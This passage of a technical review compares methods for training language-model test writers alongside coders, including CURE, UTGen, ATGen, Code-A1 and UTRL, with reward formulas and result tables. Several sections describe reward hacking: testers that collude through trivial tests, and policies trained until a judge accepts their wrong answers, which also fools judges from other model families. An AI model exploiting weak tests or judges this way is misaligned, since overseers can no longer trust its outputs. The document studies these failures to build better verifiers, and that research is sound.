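CURE needs no reference solutions, but Liang and colleagues point out that it depends on ground-truth tests. It counts a program as correct only if the program passes all of them, so bugs that these tests miss distort the tester's reward. If the ground-truth tests for the median contain only odd-length lists, CURE labels six of the eight programs correct. The valid test that expects 2.5 then fails three of those six and earns 0, while the test on [7] still earns 2. Training would therefore teach the tester to avoid the kind of test that the dataset lacks.

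### Learning from altered programs

UTGen, the method Prasad and colleagues propose, uses supervised training instead of a reward. It builds its examples from coding problems that already have solutions:

1. A language model alters a correct program to introduce a fault.
2. The model proposes inputs, and UTGen keeps those on which the correct and faulty programs give different outputs.
3. The correct program supplies the expected output, and the model writes an explanation of how to reach it.

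The tester then learns to write the explanation and the test from the problem description and the faulty program. Every training example contains a valid test that exposes a fault, so imitating the examples cannot favour trivial or impossible tests the way a poor reward does.

On the 170 faulty programs, training raised the share of tests that were valid and exposed the bug from 14.7 to 20.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 29.4 to 34.7 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Both the inputs and the expected outputs improved.

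Predicting expected outputs remained a weakness. When Prasad and colleagues used the smaller model's tests to repair faulty programs, they had it predict each output eight times and kept the most common answer. Without this vote, the share of programs repaired fell from 37.5 to 26.2 per cent. The drop was only 4 points when the tests were generated without the faulty program as input.

UTGen's training faults are also fixed in advance, which limits how difficult its tests can become.

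### Reinforcement learning against fresh bugs

*ATGen* replaces these fixed examples with rewards. Its tester reads a problem and a buggy program, then writes one test. The test earns one reward if a reference solution produces the expected output, and a second if the test is also valid and the buggy program fails it. A third reward is for correct formatting, and all three have equal weight.

The training data contain 16,822 buggy programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. As the tester improves, *ATGen* supplies harder bugs by having GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to the same problems and selecting those that pass the tester's latest test but fail the human-written tests. GPT-4o-mini itself is not trained. *ATGen* deliberately does not ask it to write faulty code, because a model asked to introduce bugs might produce artificial ones.

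The next table gives the attack rate, the paper's term for the share of tests that were valid and exposed the bug. The evaluation used 911 buggy programs, and the last column covers the third of them on which an untrained 7-billion-parameter model did worst.

| Tester | 3B | 7B | 7B, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 6.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| UTGen | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| ATGen, fixed bugs | 30.0% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
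| ATGen, fresh bugs every time | 32.4% | 34.6% | 19.7% |
| ATGen, fresh bugs once the tester catches the old one | 31.0% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs. Fresh bugs raised the 7-billion-parameter tester's attack rate from 34.0 to 37.0 per cent, or about 27 more of the 911 programs. Some of that gain came from accuracy, as the share of valid tests rose from 71.6 to 74.4 per cent. Fresh bugs improved accuracy in all three training configurations, by 1.2 to 5.7 points, but improved the choice of inputs in only two.

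The comparison probably favors ATGen, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the bugs for both ATGen's training and the evaluation, whereas UTGen learned from deliberately altered programs. A fairer comparison would use bugs from a model that neither tester had encountered in training.

*ATGen* also tested several rewards without fresh bugs. The input attack rate in this table is the share of inputs that would expose the bug if paired with the correct output.

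| Reward | Valid tests | Input attack rate | Valid tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output, plus a damaging input | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only for valid tests that expose the bug | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All three rewards | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

In the first row, the tester earned credit for a damaging input even when its expected output was wrong. It found more damaging inputs but got far more outputs wrong, so the share of useful tests hardly changed. Allowing up to 30 attempts to find a new bug, instead of 10, had a similar effect. The input attack rate rose from 48.0 to 49.9 per cent, while accuracy fell from 74.1 to 70.7 per cent.

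The strict rule in the second row is nearly the same as the one that gave Xu and colleagues' small model almost no reward. It worked here, probably because the untrained testers already succeeded often enough to learn (6.6 per cent of attempts for the smaller model and 14.4 per cent for the larger).

### Reference solutions, trusted tests and neither

For a separate objective to keep the tester from colluding with the coder by writing weak tests, evidence from outside both models must determine which tests are valid. Most of these systems have a reference solution or trusted tests during training, even if the tester needs only a problem description once trained.

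| System | What decides whether a test is valid | What decides which programs are wrong | Weights shared with the coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Programs that pass trusted tests | Trusted tests | Yes |
| TCS | Reference solution | Trusted tests | Yes |
| UTGen | Reference solution | Comparison with the reference solution | No |
| ATGen | Reference solution | Trusted tests | No |
| UTRL | Reference solution | The tester's valid tests | No |

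If CURE's tester could check its answer of 2.5 against a reference solution, a faulty program that passed the dataset's tests could not make the answer look wrong. But a reference solution can also be wrong, or too specific when a problem allows several answers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a program sorts records that share the same key. A test copied from one correct program may reject a different ordering that the problem permits.

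Lee and colleagues compared UTRL with CURE using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and 4,500 problems each. They used each tester to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. The chosen program was correct on 14.1 per cent of problems with UTRL's tests, 9.7 per cent with CURE's and 21.0 per cent with human-written ones. This favours UTRL but does not isolate the value of reference solutions, because UTRL also trains separate models for coding and testing, alternating between them.

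*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used neither kind of evidence. One model wrote eight programs and eight tests per problem. Based on which programs passed which tests, a selection rule picked a group of programs whose results agreed, and these stood in for correct ones. A test earned a reward if a program from this group passed it.

That reward alone encourages tests such as "assert True", which every working program passes. Fan and colleagues therefore also rewarded tests that fail mutants, which are copies of the chosen program with small automatic changes. They tested this addition on a 7-billion-parameter model, in a version of the method that also used ten labelled problems. The average coding score was 34.7 per cent before training, 35.3 per cent after training without the mutant reward, and 42.2 per cent with it.

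Training both the coder and the tester with no labelled problems gave a score of 35.1 to 39.8 per cent, depending on the selection rule. Training only the coder on the model's own tests gave a lower score, 31.1 per cent with a cached suite and 32.9 per cent when the model wrote the tests live. Training the tester therefore helped even without outside evidence, although its tests did not always become more accurate. Under the rule that produced the best coder, the tests' accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 84.4 to 75.2 per cent, while the share of mutants they caught rose from 6.2 to 20.1 per cent.

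Mutants discourage trivial tests but cannot correct a mistake shared by the program and the test. If the chosen median program returns the upper middle number, a test that expects 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5] earns the agreement reward. It also earns the mutant reward for rejecting any altered copy that returns the correct median, 2.5.

The selection rule can also become less reliable as the model changes. Fan and colleagues found that the share of chosen programs that failed the official tests fluctuated during training and sometimes rose, which they call selector drift. To counter it, before every training step they chose whichever of 80 settings for the rule picked correct programs most often on the ten labelled problems. This worked better than using fixed rules and adding the same ten problems to the training data. But the labels only show how well the rule works on those ten problems, and the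 programs it chooses for other problems may still share a mistake.

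## Training two separate models against each other

Code-A1, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, trains a coder and a tester with separate weights. It rewards the coder more when its programs pass and the tester more when they fail. Both models start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint, and the tester first learns the test format from examples. The two models then train together on 9,688 difficult Python problems.

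### One training step

A step covers 256 problems. For each problem:

1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads the problem and one of the programs, then writes eight suites of five tests. It does this for every program, which makes 64 suites per problem. Its prompt calls every program buggy, even the correct ones, and asks for inputs that expose the bug.
3. A sandbox runs each test's input through a reference solution. If the tester's expected output is wrong, the reference solution's output replaces it. Code-A1 discards tests that crash the reference solution or repeat another test in the suite.
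4. The sandbox runs each program against its own eight suites, and also against a replay buffer of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed.
5. GRPO updates both models.

Let *H* be the share of buffered tests that a program passes and *N* the share of new tests that it passes. The coder's reward is

*R*coder = (*H* + *N*) / 2,

with *N* averaged over the program's eight suites. If the buffer holds no tests for the problem, the reward is just *N*.

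The tester receives a reward for each suite:

*R*tester = α*V* + (1 − α)*D*.

Here *V* is the share of tests that were valid as the tester wrote them. A test with a wrong expected output doesn't count towards *V*, even though Code-A1 corrects and keeps it. *D* measures difficulty and equals 1 − *N* when the buffer is empty and (*H* − *N* + 1) / 2 otherwise, where *N* now refers to that suite alone. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments.

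*H* has little effect on the tester's training, even though the formula appears to reward the tester for writing harder tests than those in the buffer. GRPO compares the eight suites for one program with each other, and *H* is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. The only effect of a filled buffer on the tester's training is to halve the influence of difficulty relative to validity. *H* does affect the coder's training, because it differs from program to program.

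To keep the two models' training balanced, Code-A1 updates the tester on only eight of the 64 suites, those for the program whose suites received the most varied rewards.

### Why validity needs its own reward

This example uses the faulty median program that returns the upper middle number on even-length lists, with an empty buffer. The table shows what three suites would earn at different values of α.

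| Suite of five tests | Valid as written | Faulty program fails, after correction | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-length lists, right answers | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Even-length lists, right answers | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even-length lists, upper middle number as the answer | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At α = 0, the tester earns as much with wrong answers as with right ones, because the reference solution corrects them. At α = 1, an easy suite earns as much as a demanding one, a flaw shared by the simple validity rewards described earlier. Only the middle setting favours the suite that is both valid and demanding.

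The experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter models followed this pattern. Wang and colleagues rate testers by multiplying test accuracy by the mutation score described earlier. The untrained tester scored 3.63. Training with α = 0 raised this only to 3.94, and the tester's output became erratic, so it found hard tests by chance instead of learning to write them. With α = 0.5 the score was 7.14. With α = 1 the tester settled on trivial tests, which inflated the coder's reward but gave it little to learn from. The coder also performed best with α = 0.5, averaging 56.95 per cent on three coding benchmarks.

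Xu and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained a model only to write valid tests. This training used the same computing budget as their two-stage method, but it gave only modest gains when the model used its tests to choose among programs.

Having the tester write the expected outputs matters much less for the coder than for the tester. In another run, the tester wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every output. The coder's average fell by just 0.36 points, to 56.59. The tester's accuracy dropped to 11.18 per cent, below its level before training, so a tester trained this way is of little use without reference solutions.

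### What opposition and separation each prevent

Opposed rewards and separate weights prevent weak tests in different ways. If the tester were rewarded when programs passed, its updates would follow *T*, the tester term in the earlier gradient, towards easier tests. Opposed rewards make the updates follow −*T* instead. Ignoring validity, a small step of size η then changes the pass rate by about −η(*T* · *T*), which is never positive.

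Separate weights remove *C* · *T*, the side effect that training the coder has on the tests, but what the tester learns still depends on its own reward. If both models received more reward when programs passed, the tester would still drift towards easy tests.

Nor do opposed rewards require separate weights, since the single model in the self-play run in *Code-A1* had them too.

### Results at three sizes

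The next table gives the coder's average on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The self-play figures are for the single model described earlier, which wrote the tests without seeing the programs.

| Model size | Before training | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

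Code-A1 had the highest average at all three sizes, though by small margins. It beat self-play by 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points, and human-written tests by 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35. Without repeated training runs, the lead at 7 billion parameters could easily be chance. Code-A1's lead at all three sizes is somewhat better evidence than any single gap.

The separate testers were more accurate than the self-play models, but they caught fewer altered programs.

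| Model size | Test accuracy, self-play | Test accuracy, Code-A1 | Mutation score, self-play | Mutation score, Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.39 | 27.05 | 28.91 | 26.41 |
| 3 billion | 29.64 | 30.86 | 50.92 | 49.56 |
| 7 billion | 35.13 | 37.15 | 55.57 | 53.14 |

This is surprising for a tester trained to expose faults. The benchmark may not measure the skill the tester learned, since small automatic changes to correct functions differ from the mistakes a coder makes. Still, nothing in the table suggests that training two separate models against each other made the tests more discriminating than self-play did.

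*Code-A1* also reports that its 7-billion-parameter coder beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained with CURE, by 70.72 to 68.05. The starting models explain much of this lead, because Code-A1 began with a model specialised for programming that scored 68.35 before this training.

### Does separation explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues attribute the lead over self-play to their use of two separate models. They argue that this separation makes it safe for the tester to read the programs, and that reading them lets it target particular bugs. Their results at 1.5 billion parameters test part of this argument.

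| | Tester reads the programs | Tester sees only the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | 56.95 | 55.00 |
| One shared model | Not run | 55.88 |

When the separate tester could not see the code, the coder trained with it scored 1.95 points lower and fell below self-play on all three benchmarks. The measured gain therefore depends on the tester's white-box access, and separate weights alone did not produce it.

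The two black-box runs may differ in more than whether the coder and test generator share weights. In self-play, all eight programs for a problem face the same tests. In Code-A1, each program faces its own suites, so a faulty program can beat a better one if its tests are easier. The paper doesn't specify whether the black-box version of Code-A1 did this too. If it did, the coder's reward was noisier, with no targeted tests to make up for it. A shared model also practises predicting what programs return, which might improve its coding. With one run of each, the 0.88-point gap may also be due to chance.

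Using separate models could still matter indirectly if a shared model would collapse when shown its own code, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a white-box self-play run.

### UTRL: taking turns

UTRL also trains two separate models, but it doesn't show the tester the programs, and it trains the models in turns rather than together. Lee and colleagues started both models from Qwen3-4B and used 15,249 competitive-programming problems with reference solutions. They trained the tester for 50 steps, then the coder for 330, then the tester for another 170.

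The tester's main reward is the discrimination reward described earlier, the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. For *n* programs (eight in these experiments), it is

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − Π pass(*c*, *t*)],

where the sum runs over programs *c* and the product over the valid tests *t* in the suite.

Code-A1 rewards the tester for every test that a program fails, while UTRL rewards it once for each program that fails any test. For the eight median programs, UTRL gives a suite with one even-length list and eleven odd-length ones 0.625, the same as a suite of twelve even-length lists. Its tester gains nothing by adding tests for a fault it has already exposed and does better to look for a different one. The coder, however, is rewarded for the share of valid tests that it passes. With the single even-length list, the program that fails on even lengths still gets 11/12,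 well above the group average, so the coder is hardly discouraged from making that fault even though the tester gets full credit for exposing it.

The tester's total reward is 0.85 times *D* plus 0.15 times a separate validity reward. Lee and colleagues tried other weights, training for 50 steps with each, then used the resulting tests to choose the best of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B.

| Weight on discrimination | Valid tests | Chosen programs that were correct |
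|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 11.5% |

Dropping the validity reward did less damage in UTRL than in Code-A1. UTRL's discrimination reward excludes invalid tests instead of correcting them, so the tester still has to write some tests with correct answers to earn any reward.

After training, the coder solved 15.3 per cent of 945 test problems on its first attempt. The same model reached 15.9 per cent when trained on the dataset's own tests and stayed below 12 per cent when trained on tests written by GPT-4o. Black-box testing by a separate model can thus work nearly as well as trusted tests, despite the weak black-box result in *Code-A1*. But the published schedule has only one phase of coder training, and it used a tester that had been frozen after 50 steps of its own training. The coder's score is therefore better evidence for using a briefly trained,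 frozen tester than for prolonged competition between the two models.

Competition made the tester's task harder. Its discrimination reward was 0.626 at the end of its first phase, but only 0.375 when it was frozen and tested against the retrained coder. Better programs explain part of that fall, but probably not most of it. About 85 per cent of the coder's programs were still wrong, so if both figures describe similar problems, the tester's valid tests caught only about 44 per cent of the wrong programs, down from at least 63 per cent before.

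Another 170 steps of tester training raised the reward to 0.447, and the new tests were better for choosing among programs. A third round brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger tester could sustain the progress longer.

### When the tester copies the code's mistakes

The experiments with buggy code showed that a tester that reads a program may mistake the program's bugs for intended behaviour. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) cites a measurement of this risk, in which tests written after the code caught 14 per cent of faults, while independent tests caught 25 per cent.

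The figures come from *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), which collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three Python benchmarks. Each program ran without crashing and failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, so its fault was fairly subtle. The 14 per cent figure is for tests the model wrote in the same conversation in which it had apparently just written the faulty program. The 25 per cent figure is for tests it wrote in a new conversation, given only the task description.

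Fault detection was still 13.2 points lower on average when the researchers put the program and the description into a fresh prompt than when they gave the description alone, so the conversation was not the cause. Giving the models the description along with the program made little difference compared with the program alone, which suggests that they relied mainly on the program once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't solve the problem.

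Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test's input triggered the fault, making the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. A test detects the fault only if the reference solution passes it and the faulty program fails it. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. Seeing the code therefore probably made the expected outputs less accurate without making the choice of inputs worse, though the researchers did not check the outputs directly.

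The reference check in Code-A1 corrects this error. If the tester reads the faulty median program and gives 3 as the expected output for [1, 3, 2, 5], the check replaces it with the reference solution's answer, 2.5. The test then fails the faulty program instead of the correct ones, and the tester loses some of its validity reward. With this correction, any input that triggers a fault also detects it. This may be why access to the code helped in *Code-A1* but hurt in the experiments of Konstantinou and colleagues. Other possible reasons are that Code-A1's tester was trained for the task and was told in its prompt that the program was buggy.

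A reference solution can't supply inputs that the tester never tries, and it must itself be free of the mistake. Chauhan and colleagues demonstrated this on a different task, predicting what a program will print. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote specifications, programs and function calls, and trained on those of its answers that matched an answer key.

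When the key came from running the model's own program, the key contained the same misreading on all 1,302 audited tasks. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer at most 3 per cent of the time. When the key came from a program by the original model, which did not have the misreading, the figure was 23 to 58 per cent across four runs. For code, this means that expected outputs obtained by running a program are trustworthy only if the program's author understood the problem, so a reference solution by the coder itself would add little protection.

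Even a correct key barely reduced a second misreading, which the model made on nearly every attempt. Training used only tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. The model almost never solved the tasks affected by this misreading, so most of them were excluded. GRPO likewise gets no training signal from a group in which every program receives the same failing reward.

*Code-A1* also includes a reference solution that is too specific. The problem about sets of three numbers does not specify an order, but the tests require the program's list to match the reference solution's exactly, so a correct program fails if it lists the sets in a different order. Training encourages an opposed tester to find such inputs, because it earns the same reward for a harmless difference as for a real bug.

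### Instability and cycling

Two models that train against each other can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the tester writes only even-length lists, and the coder responds with a program that always averages two elements, which fails on odd-length lists. The tester then switches to odd lengths, the coder returns to its old program, and the cycle repeats. Unlike many competitive games, coding offers a way out, because a correct program passes every valid test. The cycle can continue only while the coder hasn't found such a program.

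Code-A1's replay buffer discourages such cycles. If the tester writes tests with even-length lists while the buffer holds tests with odd-length ones, a program that handles only even lengths scores 0.5 and a correct program scores 1. Without the buffer, both would score 1. A test's count rises by one when a program fails it and falls by one when a program passes it. The test leaves the buffer when its count reaches zero.

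Removing the buffer lowered the coder's average from 56.95 to 55.78, while the tester's combined score barely changed, from 7.14 to 6.99. This fits the formulas, in which the buffered pass rate affects the coder but cancels out for the tester. Wang and colleagues conclude that the buffer keeps the coder from forgetting earlier fixes. They also found that the numbers of tests entering and leaving the buffer converged, which they interpret as a balance between the models. But the 111 steps covered each problem only about three times, too few to show a cycle on any one problem.

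The buffer stores only tests that some program has failed. If every early program handled odd-length lists, the buffer contains none, and a coder that later starts failing on them is not penalised until the tester generates another. Chauhan and colleagues observed a comparable overcorrection. As their model learned to include the limit in "at most *n*", it also began to count values above the limit. On lists that did not contain the limit, the share of answers that were too high rose from 1–7 per cent to 18–38 per cent. The model had written only four such lists among 10,924 tasks, so training almost never corrected the new error.

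Instability can also arise if only one side's reward depends on outside evidence. In the output-prediction experiments of Pu and colleagues, the model collapsed when nothing filtered its training data and it earned rewards for agreeing with itself. Giving the task-writing role access to the correct answers made the model collapse faster. In Code-A1 and UTRL, both sides' rewards depend on outside evidence, because they come from tests checked against the reference solution.

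### The cost of a second model

Training a second model takes memory and computing time that could go to the coder. In their default 1.5-billion-parameter setup, Wang and colleagues assign four GPUs to each model, while their single-model runs use all eight GPUs for one model.

White-box testing requires generating more tests because the tester must write new ones for each program. Code-A1 generates 64 suites per problem, while self-play generates eight and uses them for all the programs. With 256 problems per step, Code-A1 generates 16,384 suites instead of 2,048, and the tester trains on only an eighth of them. Running the tests takes about the same compute in both designs because each program is run against eight suites.

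With this extra work, a 7-billion-parameter coder scored about a third of a point higher than with self-play. A developer could offset some of the work by reusing the finished tester, whose cached tests trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coder to within 0.20 points of live co-training. However, both Code-A1 and UTRL need a reference solution for every training problem, and Code-A1 has been demonstrated only on single Python functions with tests that compare one output.

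## Taking the tester from another model family

*Code-A1* starts its coder and tester from the same checkpoint, so both inherit that checkpoint's mistakes. A tester that is a frozen copy of the coder's starting model inherits them too. A cross-family tester, which comes from a different developer's line of models, may not make those mistakes, because its developer used different training data and methods. For example, if the coder's family tends to return the upper middle number as the median of an even-length list, another family may not. How much this helps depends on how much the two models' errors overlap and how good the tester is.

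### The cost of overlapping errors

Suppose the coder gets a share *a* of cases wrong and the tester's tests miss a share *b*. A faulty program earns full reward when both happen on the same case, and the probability of this is

*P*(both) = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of error. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to occur on the same cases. If each model fails on 20 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, they fail together on 4 per cent. At a correlation of 0.6, they fail together on 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6 per cent of cases. The tester then misses 68 per cent of the coder's mistakes instead of 20 per cent.

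Training makes the errors from this overlap last, because the policy learns to exploit whatever a fixed tester accepts. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and training removes every program they reject while keeping the rest in the same proportions. After training, 4.8 per cent of programs would be faulty if the errors were independent, and 14.5 per cent if their correlation were 0.6.

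The next table applies the formula to four invented testers, with a coder that gets 20 per cent of cases wrong.

| Tester | Cases it misses | Correlation with the coder | Cases where both fail | Share of the coder's mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally strong | 20% | 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| Other family, equally strong | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |
| Other family, weaker | 50% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 80% |
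| Same family, stronger | 5% | 0.4 | 4.5% | 22% |

Of the four testers, the stronger one from the coder's own family is the best and the weaker cross-family one is the worst. Between the two equally strong testers, the cross-family one is better. A tester that misses 5 per cent of cases leaves the coder's errors undetected in at most 5 per cent, whatever its family, because the two models cannot fail together on more cases than the tester misses. A tester that misses half of the cases leaves errors undetected in 10 per cent, even if its errors are independent of the coder's.

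The formula also leaves out invalid tests. A weaker tester usually writes more of them, and in *ATGen* they seem to have been the main reason two of the three testers trained the coder so poorly.

### Do different families make different mistakes?

The largest measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice questions, not code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, and Hugging Face's, with 349. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard. If models picked wrong options at random, those rates would be 33 and 13 per cent.

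They then estimated that, on Hugging Face's leaderboard, agreement between two models rises by 6.6 percentage points if they share a developer and by 7.6 if they share a base architecture. Pairs that shared neither agreed about 40 per cent of the time, and pairs of similar accuracy that shared both would agree about 14 points more often. Changing family therefore reduces the overlap but leaves most of it in place.

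On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 points more often than models from different developers. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. A stronger tester makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be ones that a strong coder also makes.

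Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A few wrong options are more tempting than the rest, and if the official answer is wrong, two accurate models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. An expected output in code can take many more values than a multiple-choice answer, so two models will seldom agree on a wrong one by chance, but they can still agree on a tempting one, such as the upper middle number.

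A developer's name is also an unreliable guide to how much two models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that text-unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures similarity differently, using the probability that each model gives to every option. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues cite an example of the problem from before language models, an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

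Differences in accuracy can also bias how one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, counting another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks correct answers to it as wrong. A tester that works out expected outputs has the same limitation, so a coder that becomes better than its tester will lose reward for some correct programs, even if the tester comes from another family.

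### Wrong answers that fool several families

Chauhan and colleagues cite *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which found that wrong answers accepted by one judge also fool judges from other families. The judges in that paper are models that assess an answer by reading it. In the main experiments, the answers are solutions to school mathematics problems, and no tests are run.

In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them and was trained to produce more of those it accepted. Zhou had it answer without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent and left many errors to exploit. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, but accuracy did not change. Other models then judged the same answers, and the table shows the share of wrong answers each accepted.

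| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

The policy had never trained against the Llama or Gemma judge, yet both accepted more of its errors after training. Their acceptance rates rose less (9 and 15 points) than those of the two Qwen judges (26 and 20), so the effect carried over only partly to the other model families. Gemma's rate also had less room to rise, because it started at 76 per cent.

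Training against a judge from another family reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy ended at 40 points with Llama as the judge, compared with 61 points when Qwen3-4B judged itself on the same questions. Llama was also the stricter judge before training, which may explain some of the difference.

A crossed comparison, in which one judge from each of two families scores one policy from each family, can separate the effect of a judge's family from that of its strictness, because a lenient judge is lenient towards both policies. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, and the results before training allow a rough comparison of this kind.

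| Author of the wrong answers | Accepted by Qwen3-4B | Accepted by Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.5% | 54% |

Gemma judged both models' answers more leniently, by about 15 percentage points on average. The judges accepted an average of 59.6 per cent of wrong answers from their own family and 55.5 per cent from the other. This family effect of about 4 points is much smaller than the difference between the judges. It could also be chance, since the Gemma row is based on fewer than 200 wrong answers and the two experiments used different samples and settings. The same design would work for code, with two coders, two testers and a count of the faulty programs that each tester's suites accept.

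Zhou also had judges read, but not run, programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written for LiveCodeBench problems without being trained against a judge. Hidden unit tests determined which programs were correct. The figures for correct programs are calculated from the paper's measure of how well each judge separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
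|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the author) | 45% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 87% |

The larger model from the author's family was the best judge on both counts. Llama-3.1-8B, from another family, was the worst, even though it was the largest of the three. It was of no use for this task because it rejected nearly everything with a strict prompt, including 90 per cent of the correct programs, and accepted 92 per cent of the wrong ones with a milder prompt.

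### Answering before reading the program

Zhou argues that a judge's family matters less than whether it works out its own answer before using the one it is judging. After self-play training, Qwen3-4B accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers even when its prompt told it to solve the problem again. The same model accepted 1.2 per cent of the same answers when it had to write down its own before making any comparison.

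If a judge's answer is independent of the one it is checking, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou also used this kind of judge as the reward, with Qwen3-4B solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. False approvals stayed at or near zero for both a Qwen policy and a Gemma policy, so the judge did not need to come from another family.

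A black-box tester works similarly, because it states the expected output without seeing the program. Faulty programs should therefore pass another family's tests less often than wrong answers fooled the judges who only read them. But a tester also has to choose inputs, unlike a judge checking the single answer to a mathematics problem. A tester that never tries an even-length list will miss a median function that fails only on such lists, even if every expected output is correct.

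The judge in these experiments also had a large advantage over the policy. It could reason step by step and solved about 93 per cent of the problems, while the policy could not and solved about 20 per cent. In code, both the advantage and the benefit were smaller. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs per problem and compared how often the judge approved its choice with how often that choice passed the hidden tests. Having the judge sketch a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

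### White-box testers and other models' code

A cross-family tester may be at a disadvantage if it reads the candidate program. In 2024, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* found that 11 models' tests were on average 17.1 points less accurate when the models were given faulty rather than correct code from elsewhere. The drop was 8.5 points when the code was the models' own.

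The result varied a lot between models and benchmarks. On HumanEval, GPT-4's tests were 16.1 points less accurate when its own code was faulty than when it was correct, but 6.6 points more accurate when outside code was faulty. The outside programs were picked at random from several models' failures, so they may have contained different kinds of mistakes from a model's own.

Test accuracy in this study means validity. A model might write valid tests for its own faulty program without including the input that exposes the fault, so the study does not show that models are better at finding their own bugs. The study also used models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old.

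In the newer experiments of Konstantinou and colleagues, all five models, from four developers, detected fewer faults when they could see the faulty program. The drop ranged from 9.1 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 18.2 points (GPT-4.1 mini). Changing the tester's family therefore does not remove this risk, though the experiments did not compare a model's own code with another model's.

### A tester that lacks one particular error

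Chauhan and colleagues got the benefit expected of a cross-family tester from a model in the same family. Their model's misreading of "at most *n*" began to fade only when the original model supplied the answer key. The original had the same architecture and nearly all the same training, but it did not share this misreading.

The researchers knew this because they had planted the error, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what an independent key can achieve. But the original model shared another of the trained model's errors. It counted "the *k*-th smallest" from zero in 5 to 8 per cent of the relevant tasks in some runs and 26 to 34 per cent in others. A developer who chooses a tester from another family doesn't know in advance which errors it lacks. Chauhan and colleagues did not test another family, and they conclude that the overlap has to be measured separately for each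 error.

An independent tester also cannot correct a problem statement that already contains the mistake. The researchers asked their model for tasks in which the limit does not appear in the list. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check met this request. The model often changed the specification, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". A tester from any model family will agree with the misreading if it follows such a specification. This matters for systems such as Sol-Ver, where the coder's own model writes the problems.

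### Comparisons that change strength as well as family

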